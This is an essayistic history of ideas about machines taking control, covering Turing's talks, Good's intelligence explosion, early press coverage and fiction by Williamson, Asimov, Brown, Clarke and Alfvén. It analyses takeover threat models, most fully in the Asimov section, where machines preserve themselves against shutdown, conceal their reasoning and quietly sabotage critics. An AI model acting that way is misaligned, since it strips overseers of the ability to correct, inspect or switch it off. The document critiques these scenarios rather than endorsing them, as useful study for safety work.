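The BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951) on 15 May 1951 and repeated it on 3 July, in a series by British computer pioneers. The talk mainly defended the view that it is not unreasonable to call digital computers brains. But Turing also said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than we do. People might keep it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, but they would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility of the pig or the rat overtaking us, which worries nobody because it would take millions of years. He considered the danger from machines closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

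The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), was for *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester. Turing assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, because intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He predicted that the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'."

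In one talk people may still be able to switch the machines off and only their pride suffers, while in the other they lose control. Turing did not explain how machines would get from being cleverer to being in charge. Cleverness alone doesn't put anyone in charge, and a country's best mathematician seldom runs it. Butler's novel offers an explanation. People keep building and improving machines for profit until they can't manage without them, so the machines gain control without conquering anyone. Turing did not say which part of the book he meant, but if he had this route in mind, the machines would not need to want power, and an off switch would be of little use because people would depend on the machines too much to press it.

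Turing had known *Erewhon* since his youth. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes his mother, who recalled his fondness for the novel and thought it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. Turing listed its chapters "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

In that paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, a process he compared to evolution. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would work faster than evolution, because an experimenter can use intelligence to choose the changes instead of waiting for the fittest to survive. That would make being surpassed by machines a nearer danger than being surpassed by pigs.

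### How seriously Turing meant it

People were already unsure in 1949 whether Turing was serious. That June the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave a lecture in London against the idea of thinking machines, and The Times highlighted his remark that no machine could write a sonnet from emotions it had felt. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the human intellect. He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The British Medical Journal supposed that he was probably not being very serious. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, took him seriously and wrote to The Times urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He also mentioned the precautions that Butler's Erewhonians took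 against hostile machines.

Scholars have disagreed in much the same way. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the predictions of 1951 "comic-strip stuff", while Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery with a serious side. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire aimed at intellectuals whose status depended on being the ones who think. He finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1948 report, for instance, Turing listed objections to intelligent machinery, beginning with people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. He observed that intellectuals had more to lose than others. In 1950 he called a similar objection "heads in the sand".

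Turing repeated these ideas over five years, so it is hard to dismiss the talks as jokes for the radio. They are good evidence that he believed machines could surpass people, but much weaker evidence that he was afraid of it. Gonçalves goes further and suggests that Turing expected his learning machines, taught by individuals and not by companies or states, to help spread power through society. A colleague remembered him imagining proud owners repeating the funny thing their machine had said that morning. But on the air he described machines taking control of people, which is very different from spreading power among them. The only safeguard he offered was switching the machines off. He was probably serious about what machines could do, and rather enjoyed the thought that the news would hurt people's pride.

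### Good's intelligence explosion

Turing said that the machines would pull ahead quickly but gave only a sketch of why. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave a short argument for it, which runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
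3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

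John W. Campbell had written about machines designing better machines in a 1932 magazine story, and Good thought it curious that people so seldom raised the idea outside science fiction. He also answered an objection from a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

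The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth requires more than Good stated. His definition compares the machine with any one person, but a large team with an enormous budget would presumably have built it. A machine could outdo each engineer on the team but not the whole team working together. Running many copies might close that gap, if someone could pay for them.

The argument also depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 and its successor adds 0.5. If each later machine adds half as much as the one before, the total goes to 1.75, then 1.875, and never reaches 2. Every machine has designed a better one, just as Good said, but nothing has exploded. If each machine is instead one and a half times as able as the last, the tenth successor is almost 58 times as able as the first machine. Good's premises are compatible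 with either result. (They also leave open whether a single number can measure ability at all.)

Good expected machine intelligence to rise steeply with spending. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that building a machine only as clever as a man would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, it was fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had been more optimistic still, writing that once engineers could match the latent intelligence of a baby, a small percentage increase in cost would get them to the baby Newton and beyond. The argument has some force, since Newton's brain presumably took no more resources to produce than anyone else's. But this shows only that small differences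 matter a great deal within the human range, not that they continue to matter above it.

Physical limits could slow the process too. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer must still wait for a factory to go up or an experiment to finish. Good thought that simulating all of a person's neurons, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars. If every generation of machines needed new hardware on that scale, someone would have to pay for it each time. Better programs for existing hardware would avoid much of the cost and delay.

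Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, because a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He thought such a ceiling was unlikely. An editor's note in the essay added that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and in his 1965 paper he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He underestimated how hard it would be to build the first machine, but that doesn't affect what would happen after someone built it.

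### "Docile enough"

Good's condition requires the machine to tell people how to control it. If it is docile enough to answer honestly, people have already solved a large part of the problem before asking. If it isn't, its answer may be false, and people may be unable to tell because they are much less intelligent than the machine.

People may be able to judge a machine's advice on how to control it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A student can follow a proof that she could never have discovered. The machine might propose a method of control that people could verify, and an honest machine could also help them design a safer successor. But people cannot check every claim on paper. If the machine says its successor will stay obedient even when nobody can stop it, they can only test this by building the successor and giving up the ability to stop it.

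Docility would also have to last through the intelligence explosion. Good stated the condition for the first machine, but the machines that mattered most would come later and be designed by other machines. If, for illustration, each redesign had an independent 1% chance of losing the trait, the chance that it remained after 100 redesigns would be about 37%. A docile machine would presumably try to pass the trait on, and if it knew how, the real chance might be much higher.

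Good had little advice on how to make a machine docile. He expected instructors to train it with positive and negative reinforcement, much as parents raise a child, which doesn't guarantee obedience. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) list him with Turing and Wiener among the computer scientists who gave early warnings, and credit him with identifying the threat that rapid self-improvement would lead to a loss of control. His condition that the machine be docile does imply that threat, but he was arguing for building the machine, and his opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building it early. He reckoned that it would be worth far more than the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world someone had estimated at 100,000 million pounds or more. He then added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might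 become redundant.

He later became less hopeful. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), quotes autobiographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in that first sentence should be "extinction".

### One machine for the world

In his 1962 essay, Good also explained why separate machines would become one. He thought it would be economical for machines to communicate so closely that they acted as a single machine. Human committees have to rely on speech, which is slow. If the machines communicated closely enough, he wrote, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

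Good thought such a union of machines would be desirable. He wanted only one of these "oracles" in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves. He called this "a possible route to world government".

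Good was partly joking, since he followed this with "Oracles of the world unite!" But the United Nations hardly seems to be in control if two machines can settle the most important political question of the Cold War between themselves. Good gave no reason to think the machines would then turn against people. He did answer the objection that machines can't have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, pointing out that a homing missile behaves as if it had them. This is a fair answer, but someone chooses the missile's target, so the example doesn't show where a machine would get an aim that conflicts with its owners' aims.

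### Electronic brains in the newspapers

Most people first learned about the computer from newspapers, which described it as a brain from the start. In February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, an electronic calculator for the US Army. In *ENIAC*, a study of how the announcement affected public perception, Martin considers the announcement a unique marker in the public consciousness because of its dramatic staging. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, news stories around the world called the machine an "electronic brain", a "wizard" and a "man-made robot brain".

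According to IEEE Spectrum, ENIAC's engineers, and not only reporters, presented it as an autonomous, intelligent machine at a time when the American military wanted to display its technological strength. The six women who operated it stayed out of sight. Seeing them at work would have made it harder to believe that the machine thought for itself.

Engineers also joked in these terms among themselves. A blog history, *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors* (2018), quotes Waldemar Kaempffert's 1946 New York Times report that computing machines behaved "as if they had a will of their own." At the engineering meeting he was covering, one scientist joked that an absent colleague could not bear to leave his new robot at home alone. Edmund Berkeley's popular book of 1949, excerpted in Florida State University's *Giant Brains*, describes ENIAC as a growing child whose father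 is the Army's Ordnance Department. It begins to earn its own living "by electronic thinking" and moves to Maryland at the age of five.

The public fear that most troubled the computer industry was that computers would take people's jobs. An article from Penn State describes cartoons in which an electronic brain takes over an employee's work, or a boss tells a man that nobody is paying him to think. The business-machine industry responded with a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs.

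Scientists had their own objections to the image. After the quarrel over sonnets, Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, published a calming note. He suggested asking whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought, and how much, before asking whether they could imitate all of it. Good recalled a common remark at computing conferences, that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought this had helped explain early machines to beginners but was becoming less useful by 1962. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, and Good thought some of these machine proofs were better than the programmers would have found themselves.

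### Useful tool and awesome thinking machine

In 1963 Robert S. Lee surveyed about 3,000 American adults about computers, and he published the results in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*. He asked whether they agreed with a series of statements, and found that the answers that went together formed two groups. The first described the computer as a beneficial tool, useful in science, business and space travel, and the second as an awesome thinking machine that might outdo people and perhaps one day run their lives.

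Lee found that the two attitudes were largely independent. Someone who thought computers were useful might or might not also find them unsettling, so a campaign could convince people that computers were useful without reducing their fear. Martin took up Lee's phrase in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993), her study of how the press had helped to spread the unsettling image of computers.

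In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and only one in ten were more excited than concerned. These results can't show whether the view of the computer as an awesome thinking machine has prevailed since Lee's survey, because the two surveys asked different things. Lee's respondents accepted or rejected particular claims about machines, and could accept both hopeful and frightening ones, while Pew's had to weigh their hopes against their worries and give one answer. The share who fear losing control of AI could be smaller than half, since some of the concerned may have been worried about jobs, fraud or cheating at school. It could also be larger, since a person can dread a takeover and be equally excited about new medicines.

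The machines have also changed. Few of the people Lee surveyed had ever used a computer, and most knew about computers from headlines about electronic brains. By 2025 many Americans had talked to an AI system.

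## Rule for our own good: Williamson's Humanoids and Asimov's Machines

Turing expected cleverer machines to take control, and Good hoped that a single one might settle the world's affairs, but neither explained why a machine would govern anyone. Two American magazine stories had already offered a reason that requires no ambition or ill will: people build the machines to look after them. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, and Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" appeared there in June 1950. John W. Campbell edited both. In his own earlier story "The Machine", a caring machine leaves because it sees that its care is ruining people, whereas Williamson's and Asimov's machines stay.

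### The free trial

Williamson's main character, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop selling the Humanoids, small black robots that run the business without human staff. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. The next morning one is waiting in his office and asks him to sign over his property in exchange for its service.

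All the Humanoids are one machine. The robot in the office explains that its kind are only the senses and limbs of a great brain, Humanoid Central, on the planet Wing IV. That planet is 109 light-years away, so a radio signal would take 109 years to arrive. Williamson therefore invented rhodomagnetism, a force that acts instantly at any distance and lets Central relay power and instructions to every unit. A Humanoid that Underhill has never met can greet him by name because a different one read his business cards the day before. He also could not hope to persuade one Humanoid to disobey, or find one that would ignore what he did, because the same mind controls them all.

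The Humanoids take over the town by ordinary commercial means. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new Humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. A customer wants her money back on an android. The Humanoids have made a large deposit at the bank, which now refuses to lend Underhill anything. They invite him to consult his attorney but tell him, "You have no choice, really." Nobody forces customers to accept the free trial, but each one who accepts makes it harder for the rest to refuse, because fewer employers, lenders and buyers are left to deal with. Butler's machines had gained ground in much the same way.

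### From traffic rules to brain surgery

The prohibitions start with things that many people would be glad to give up. Underhill may not keep his business, because the Humanoids will provide for everyone. After he drives through a stop light in a rage, a Humanoid tells him that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a Humanoid driver. Police will also disappear once a Humanoid supervises every person.

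The Humanoids ban any activity that carries some risk if a Humanoid can do it instead or people can survive without it. Almost everything carries some risk, so this reasoning rules out kitchen knives and football as well as cars. Because the Humanoids give no weight to the value of doing something for oneself, they have no reason to stop. In the end, they don't let people do anything that could hurt them, including killing themselves.

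The Humanoids promise to obey, but they refuse any order to stop guarding someone because it would expose him to harm. Although their directive does not rank obedience and protection, in practice they always put protection first.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the Humanoids. His discovery of rhodomagnetism had become a weapon in a war on Wing IV, and he wanted machines that nobody could use to fight another one. He therefore protected Central against human tampering, so well that he can't change the directive himself. He and Underhill try to destroy Central from the garage apartment and fail. The Humanoids then operate on Sledge's brain, and he wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill, terrified of the same treatment, assures them that he is perfectly happy.

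The surgery follows from the same reasoning as the traffic rules. People who hate being guarded are unhappy, and the Humanoids regard unhappiness as a harm. Relaxing the rules would let danger back in, so they change the person instead, which removes the unhappiness and keeps the safety. One Humanoid tells Underhill that they cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to another. As they understand it, the operation is consistent with this because the patient feels better afterwards. Wiener's readers would recognise Sledge's instruction as a misspecified objective, since he asked for safety and left out most of what people want to be safe for.

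Williamson later connected the story with the war, the atomic bomb, and his worry that well-meant inventions might prove disastrous in the long run. Sledge's intentions are excellent, but his mistake over the wording would have mattered much less if he had left himself a way to correct it.

### Four Machines and some surplus steel

Asimov gave his robots more careful instructions. His Three Laws of Robotics, in paraphrase, are:

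1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* dates the Three Laws of Robotics to his story "Liar!" (1941), although he first stated all three in "Runaround" (1942). He and Campbell each gave the other most of the credit for formulating them.

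"The Evitable Conflict," set in 2052, is the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), Asimov's collection of his early robot stories. A giant computer called a Machine directs the economy in each of the world's four regions. The Machines count as robots and are subject to the First Law. War, unemployment and famine have ended. People follow the Machines' instructions because they believe this is the wisest course, and one regional leader cheerfully calls his job a sinecure.

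Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces twenty thousand long tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine produces too little, and a food plant in Tientsin lays off workers. The damage is slight, but Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, thinks that peace depends on the Machines being right, and he fears the errors may be the first step towards a final war.

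Byerley considers three explanations for the errors. First, the Machines may be faulty, but the director of research insists that they correct themselves and that no human being could check them anyway. Mathematicians designed a brain that helped them design a more complicated one, and ten such steps produced the Machines. Good later described a similar process that doesn't stop at ten steps. Second, someone may have fed the Machines false data, but they reject any figure that doesn't fit everything else they know, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Byerley settles on the third explanation, disobedience. Several people involved in the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, and he thinks they are ignoring the Machines' good advice in order to discredit it.

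Byerley describes the Society's members as factory heads and company directors who resent being the Machine's "office-boy" and want to run things themselves. Deseret News (2026), in an article that rereads the story, calls the Society an activist group, which understates its members' standing.

Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist he consults, tells him that disobedience can't be the cause, because whenever a manager departs from his instructions, this becomes part of the data for the next problem. If the right output for a steelworks is 100 tons and the director always makes 10% more than he is told to, the Machine can tell him to make 91 tons and get almost exactly the right amount. If the Machine could have corrected for the directors of World Steel this way and didn't, she reasons, it must have intended the surplus. The errors all damage the careers of the Society's members, and the Machines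 are making them on purpose.

### Why the Machines protect themselves

Calvin explains that the First Law is different for a Machine. An ordinary robot deals with particular people, but a Machine works for everyone, so it must not harm humanity or allow humanity to come to harm. She reasons that economic disruption would do humanity the most harm, and that its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us," she says.

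The Machines can put their own survival ahead of obedience without breaking the Three Laws. A robot's self-preservation normally ranks below obedience, so its owner can order it to destroy itself. But once the Machines' survival is necessary to protect humanity, it falls under the First Law and takes priority over any order. The Machines protect themselves because they can't help anyone if they are destroyed, and this doesn't require them to fear death or enjoy power. Later writers would call survival an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps with almost any final aim.

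A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how easily the Machines' survival outweighs harm to a few people. Asimov's Earth has 3.3 billion inhabitants. Suppose that losing the Machines would cause each of them one month of hardship, and that the Society has only a one-in-a-million chance of bringing this about. The expected harm is 3,300 months of hardship. If the Machines remove a hundred of the Society's members from their posts and each suffers for a year, the total is 1,200 months, so removing them is the better choice even though the threat is tiny.

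In the story the penalties are mild. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, loses it to a more efficient competitor and takes a lesser job there as an engineer. Calvin says a Machine cannot harm anyone "more than minimally", and then only to save a greater number. But "minimally" here can only mean as little as the purpose requires. Demotion is enough because the Society is small and its members are dangerous only while they hold their positions. Against a mass movement, the same calculation could justify much worse harm, and no human could see the figures the Machines had used.

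The harm may also be less mild than Calvin implies. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, lost his position after a cave-in, though nobody died as far as the regional leader remembers. Villafranca swore that he had followed the Machine's answer and that it gave a different one when his superiors checked. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, and the Machine gave him figures that would make part of the works collapse.

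The extended law also leads the Machines to conceal what they do. When Byerley asks the Machine about the surplus steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that the Machine has an explanation but won't give it, because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer direct their own future. Secrecy also has a practical use that she doesn't mention, since a steel director who knew that the Machine had adjusted for his disobedience could change his habits and spoil the adjustment. Asimov's Machines benefit from the public ignorance that Dubarle thought a governing machine might depend on.

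The four Machines are, for practical purposes, a global computer-mind. They follow the same law and have much the same information, so they could reach the same policy without plotting together. They also rely on one another's results, so an error in one would affect the other three.

Calvin admits that she is guessing. Byerley's theory, that members of the Society ignored good advice, would also explain their failures, so those failures don't show which theory is right. Villafranca's complaint is better evidence for Calvin's theory, as is the Machine never having warned Vrasayana to modernise his plant. But under her theory, the Machine's refusal to explain itself also counts as evidence. A broken Machine might refuse too, and no one on Earth can inspect it.

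### "How horrible!"

Byerley reacts to this with "How horrible!" and Calvin with "Perhaps how wonderful!" Underhill would have agreed with Byerley, but Calvin has a serious case.

Byerley has already made much of Calvin's case for the Machines. He describes centuries of wars over dynasties, religion, colonies and economic systems. People thought each conflict was inevitable and could be settled only by force. Force never settled any of them, and each question eventually stopped mattering. After the invention of atomic weapons, humanity could no longer safely wait for that to happen. Asimov published the story less than a year after the first Soviet atomic test, when atomic war was a real worry. If the Machines really have ended war and hunger, and the harm is that a few powerful men have lesser jobs, most people would be foolish to refuse.

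The Machines are also gentler than their human alternative. Byerley, an elected leader, plans a purge until Calvin talks him out of it. He intends to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from every responsible post and require an oath from anyone who wants to replace them, and he concedes that this would mean giving up some civil liberties. The Machines have been dealing with the same people one at a time and leaving them able to earn a living.

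When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its future, Calvin replies that it never had one, having always been at the mercy of the weather, wars and economic forces that it didn't understand. This is her weakest argument, because forces of nature don't anticipate people's plans and act to defeat them, as the Machines can. People have no say in whether a drought comes, but they can build a reservoir to prepare for it. Calvin herself predicts that the Machines will obstruct Byerley at every turn if he moves against the Society.

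The strongest objection to the Machines concerns what happens if they are wrong. Under the original First Law, a robot has to judge whether a particular person is about to get hurt, which is often easy to see, but the extended law requires a theory of what is good for billions of people over a very long time. Calvin says nobody knows what that good is. She suggests that it might be a farming society with fewer people, or a rigid caste system, and that the Machines would then take humanity there, preferably without saying so. People who disagreed would lose their influence.

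Asimov also hints in the story that the Machines don't know everything. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region and admires them, says they still can't replace a cotton buyer. The buyer judges a bale by handling a tuft of it and can't say how he does it, so nobody can turn his knowledge into data. In Mexico, a shortage of women caused labour trouble because nobody had thought to give the Machine the relevant facts. Explaining to a computer what makes a good life must be harder than explaining what makes good cotton. Asimov seems to have felt this difficulty himself. In his novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), two robots adopt the rule about humanity and call it the Zeroth Law, because it comes before the First. One of them acts on it and breaks down because he can't be certain that he has done the right thing.

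It might seem possible to have the benefits without the risk, by letting the Machines give advice openly and keeping a way to switch them off. Under Calvin's reading the Machines could not allow this. Anyone with the power to switch them off would be a threat to humanity, and they would have to remove that person from the controls. People could agree to Machine rule once, but they could never change their minds, and neither could their grandchildren. A population that had voted unanimously for the Machines would be in the same position. (The computer in *Colossus* later makes a similar offer of peace, with nuclear missiles to back it up.)

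The Humanoids have a much cruder idea of harm than Calvin attributes to the Machines, so Williamson's story does not refute her. A Machine that cared about happiness as she understands it would presumably notice that Underhill was miserable with nothing to do, and might arrange for him to have a business and a few manageable worries. Life is far better under the Machines than under the Humanoids, but people have no more power over one than over the other. If the Machines' idea of human good ever came to resemble the Humanoids', nobody could correct it. That is a good reason to share Byerley's horror, even if everything the Machines have done so far has been for the best.

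### The Frankenstein complex

Asimov thought the common fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers was unreasonable, and he called it the Frankenstein complex, after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. Googe (2017), in a thesis on the robot stories, argues that Asimov kept his faith in technology through the Second World War, believing it could help humanity and even prevent conflict, and that he wrote to counter his culture's doubts about it.

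"Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot*, shows the fear of robots that Asimov was responding to. Mrs Weston wants to get rid of the robot that looks after her eight-year-old daughter. "It has no soul, and no one knows what it may be thinking," she says, and she worries that some little part might come loose and send it berserk. The neighbours keep their children away, and New York has banned robots from the streets at night. Her husband answers that the First Law makes it mathematically impossible for Robbie to hurt anyone, a guarantee that no human nursemaid comes with. He is right, and the robot is devoted to the child.

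Mr Weston's answer still holds in "The Evitable Conflict", as far as it goes. No part comes loose, and the Machines don't hate their makers and are faithful to the First Law as they understand it. But they have taken charge of the world, got rid of their critics and refused to tell the elected leader why. Mrs Weston was wrong to expect a breakdown, but she was right that nobody knows what the thing may be thinking, and by 2052 even the director of research can't check the Machines. The Society for Humanity was closer to the truth than she was. Its members warned that the Machines would take away human initiative, and Byerley points out that on Calvin's account they were correct.

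An EBSCO reference entry describes the Machines as making human conflict avoidable but also making themselves indispensable. Asimov had always defended robots on the grounds that people could rely on how they were built. That defence works well for a robot nursemaid that its owner can return to the manufacturer, as Mrs Weston proposes to do, but it is much less reassuring when a machine can prevent its own return.

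Calvin does not seem to notice the difference. She tells her story to a reporter whose articles may reach three billion readers, although by her own theory knowing it would hurt people. Before she begins, she reassures him about robots in general: "Human-made! If necessary, human-destroyed!", but by her own account of the Machines, that had stopped being true at least five years earlier.

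## The network that becomes a mind: Brown, Clarke, Alfvén and the global brain researchers

The people in Asimov's story deliberately built the Machines to run the world economy. In another version of the fear, people create a ruler by accident. They connect machines for some ordinary purpose, such as better telephone calls, and the connected system turns out to have a mind. This is worse in one way, because Asimov's engineers could at least write a First Law, whereas nobody would have chosen the aims of an accidental mind.

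### Brown's supercalculator

Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954) tells this version in fewer than 300 words. In front of television cameras, Dwar Ev solders the last connection with gold and throws a switch that joins the giant computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine with the knowledge of all the galaxies. Dwar Reyn first asks it whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

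The story came out in September 1954 in Brown's collection *Angels and Spaceships*. It is a joke that works because the machine gets a mind, a wish to stay switched on and the power to kill all at once, though Dwar Ev had only connected some calculators. A reader can explain the wish as an instrumental goal, like the self-preservation of Asimov's Machines. But knowledge alone does not explain the power to kill, since even a machine that knew everything about the weather would need equipment to throw lightning.

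Brown explains more convincingly why nobody stops the machine in time. The engineers connect all the planets without first testing the idea on two or three. They have no reason to switch the machine off until it answers, and by then it can stop them.

### Clarke's telephone exchanges

In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke proposed using satellites to relay signals around the world. In his story "Dial F for Frankenstein", such satellites cause a disaster. The story first appeared in Playboy in January 1965, according to the index published by Locus. In the story, satellites have just joined the world's automatic telephone exchanges into one network. That night every telephone in the world rings at the same moment, and people who answer hear only a strange noise.

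Some telephone engineers discuss it the next day. One of them points out that a brain and a telephone exchange are both elaborately connected systems of switches. A colleague objects that the brain has about fifteen billion neurons, far more than an exchange has switches. The first man suggests that the exchanges, now linked, have together passed a critical size and become conscious, and that the ringing was the cry of a newborn. The network can sense the world through broadcasting stations and radar, and it can use any remote-controlled equipment as a limb. Like other babies, it will look for food and play with whatever it can reach. News of accidents and failing systems comes in as the engineers talk, and by the time people try to shut down the satellites, it is too late.

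Clarke defended half of this reasoning in his essay *The Mind of the Machine*. He wrote that everyone already knows one thinking machine, "a late-type model sitting on his shoulders", and asked what the brain could be if it is not a machine. Many scientists would agree with him. But if the brain is a machine, it follows only that some machines can think. It doesn't follow that a large enough network would think, just as a large enough waterworks couldn't replace a heart, even though a heart is a pump.

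The engineer's numbers also do little to support his argument. Later counts put the human brain at about 86 billion neurons, of which some 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, so his figure fits the cortex better than the whole brain. Common estimates put the number of devices connected to the internet today at around 20 billion. If each device counts as one neuron, the internet has passed the size at which Clarke's network woke but is well short of a whole brain. But each device contains many switches. Since the early 2020s, the main chip in an expensive phone has contained more than fifteen billion transistors, each of which can work as a switch. On the engineer's reasoning, one such phone should be enough to produce a mind, but none has become conscious.

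### What a count of switches leaves out

A neuron may have thousands of connections, and a brain learns because experience strengthens some and weakens others. The telephone exchanges of 1965 set up a route when somebody dialled and dropped it when the caller hung up, so one call did nothing to improve the next. Samuel's checkers program, which ran on one computer, was a better learner than the whole telephone network.

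A telephone network also lacks anything that would make it act as a single unit. A call in Leeds and a call in Lima may use the same satellite, but neither affects the other. Engineers treat any leak between calls, known as crosstalk, as a fault and work hard to prevent it. In a brain, however, signals from the eyes and ears have to affect each other, because the animal has only one body to move.

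Clarke gives the network aims by calling it a baby. But babies are hungry because they descend from animals that looked for food, while those that didn't left no descendants. Alfred Marshall's self-copying machines would have got their drive to keep going in the same way. Clarke's network has no ancestors, so although it needs electricity, as a lamp does, nothing in its history would make it look for some.

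Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, wanted a worldwide machine mind. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, written in about 1996, he predicted that the internet would grow into a largely autonomous intelligence within a couple of decades. But he thought that connecting intelligent programs at random was no more likely to produce a mind than wiring together pieces of cortex "willy-nilly". He thought the parts had to be cleverly organised, and he offered his own theory of how to do it.

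Size does matter once a system has a way to use it. Goertzel argued that some processes are inefficient in a small system but vastly more efficient above a certain size. Today's language models offer some support for this, because larger ones have acquired abilities that nobody programmed in individually. However, their developers gave them a way to learn and trained them on an enormous amount of text, whereas Clarke's engineers supplied only the connections. An unplanned mind is therefore easier to believe in if people are trying to build systems that learn and act, and get more than they intended.

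Goertzel also had a practical reason for expecting the mind to be spread across the world. No single computer of the time was powerful enough to support one. He imagined somebody spending three years wiring together 100,000 of the best chips. Because chip speeds doubled every eighteen months, the finished machine would be only as powerful as 25,000 of the chips on sale by then. The web avoided this problem because its users were always replacing their computers. But companies built huge machines anyway. In 2024 xAI put about 100,000 advanced chips into one data centre within months. The most capable AI systems now run mainly in data centres whose owners can turn off the power, which nobody could do to a mind spread across everyone's computers.

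### Alfvén's handover

*The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén, 1966) describes a computer network that comes to run the world without ever becoming conscious. Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1970, published the book under the name Olof Johannesson. Its narrator, a historian in the distant future, thinks the purpose of evolution was to produce the computer, and that life and humanity were a necessary detour because geology could not produce one directly. The narrator's calendar starts from the first computer's first signal.

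The handover starts in business. A computer tells a manager that one of his three plans would lose money, one would make a little and one would make a lot, so he picks the third. The calculation is far too complicated for him to check, and anyone can pick the largest of three numbers, so when he goes on holiday he leaves the choice to the computer. Eventually the computer thinks up the plans as well. The manager gave up his decisions for convenience, but once a firm uses computers to buy, its suppliers have to use computers to sell, because "Only a computer could out-talk a computer."

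Other institutions follow. A legal computer passes sentence about a second after receiving the evidence. Anyone convicted may appeal, but he has to find an error in the wiring diagrams and mile-long tapes he is given. Schools close because anyone can look up anything at home. Patients travel on conveyor belts through automatic "health factories", which the narrator regrets also produce some waste. Everyone has to wear a minitotal, a wristwatch-sized telephone and television that lets computers locate the wearer. Computers also use it to run psychological tests, and they have likely criminals locked up for treatment before they commit a crime. The narrator considers it very fortunate that the device did not exist in the age of dictators.

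The government accidentally abolishes itself by approving a new computer that technicians have proposed to reorganise the administration. The ministers fail to see from the wiring diagram that it will put them out of work. They try to regain power, but none of them can program. As a consolation, they may sign their names once on every mile of tape from a gilded machine with a crown on top. Later, every citizen becomes a member of parliament. Computers list the proposals with the best one first, and people can fit a device that automatically votes for Proposal No. 1. Anyone who thinks he understands a bill better than the computers can switch the device off and vote for No. 2.

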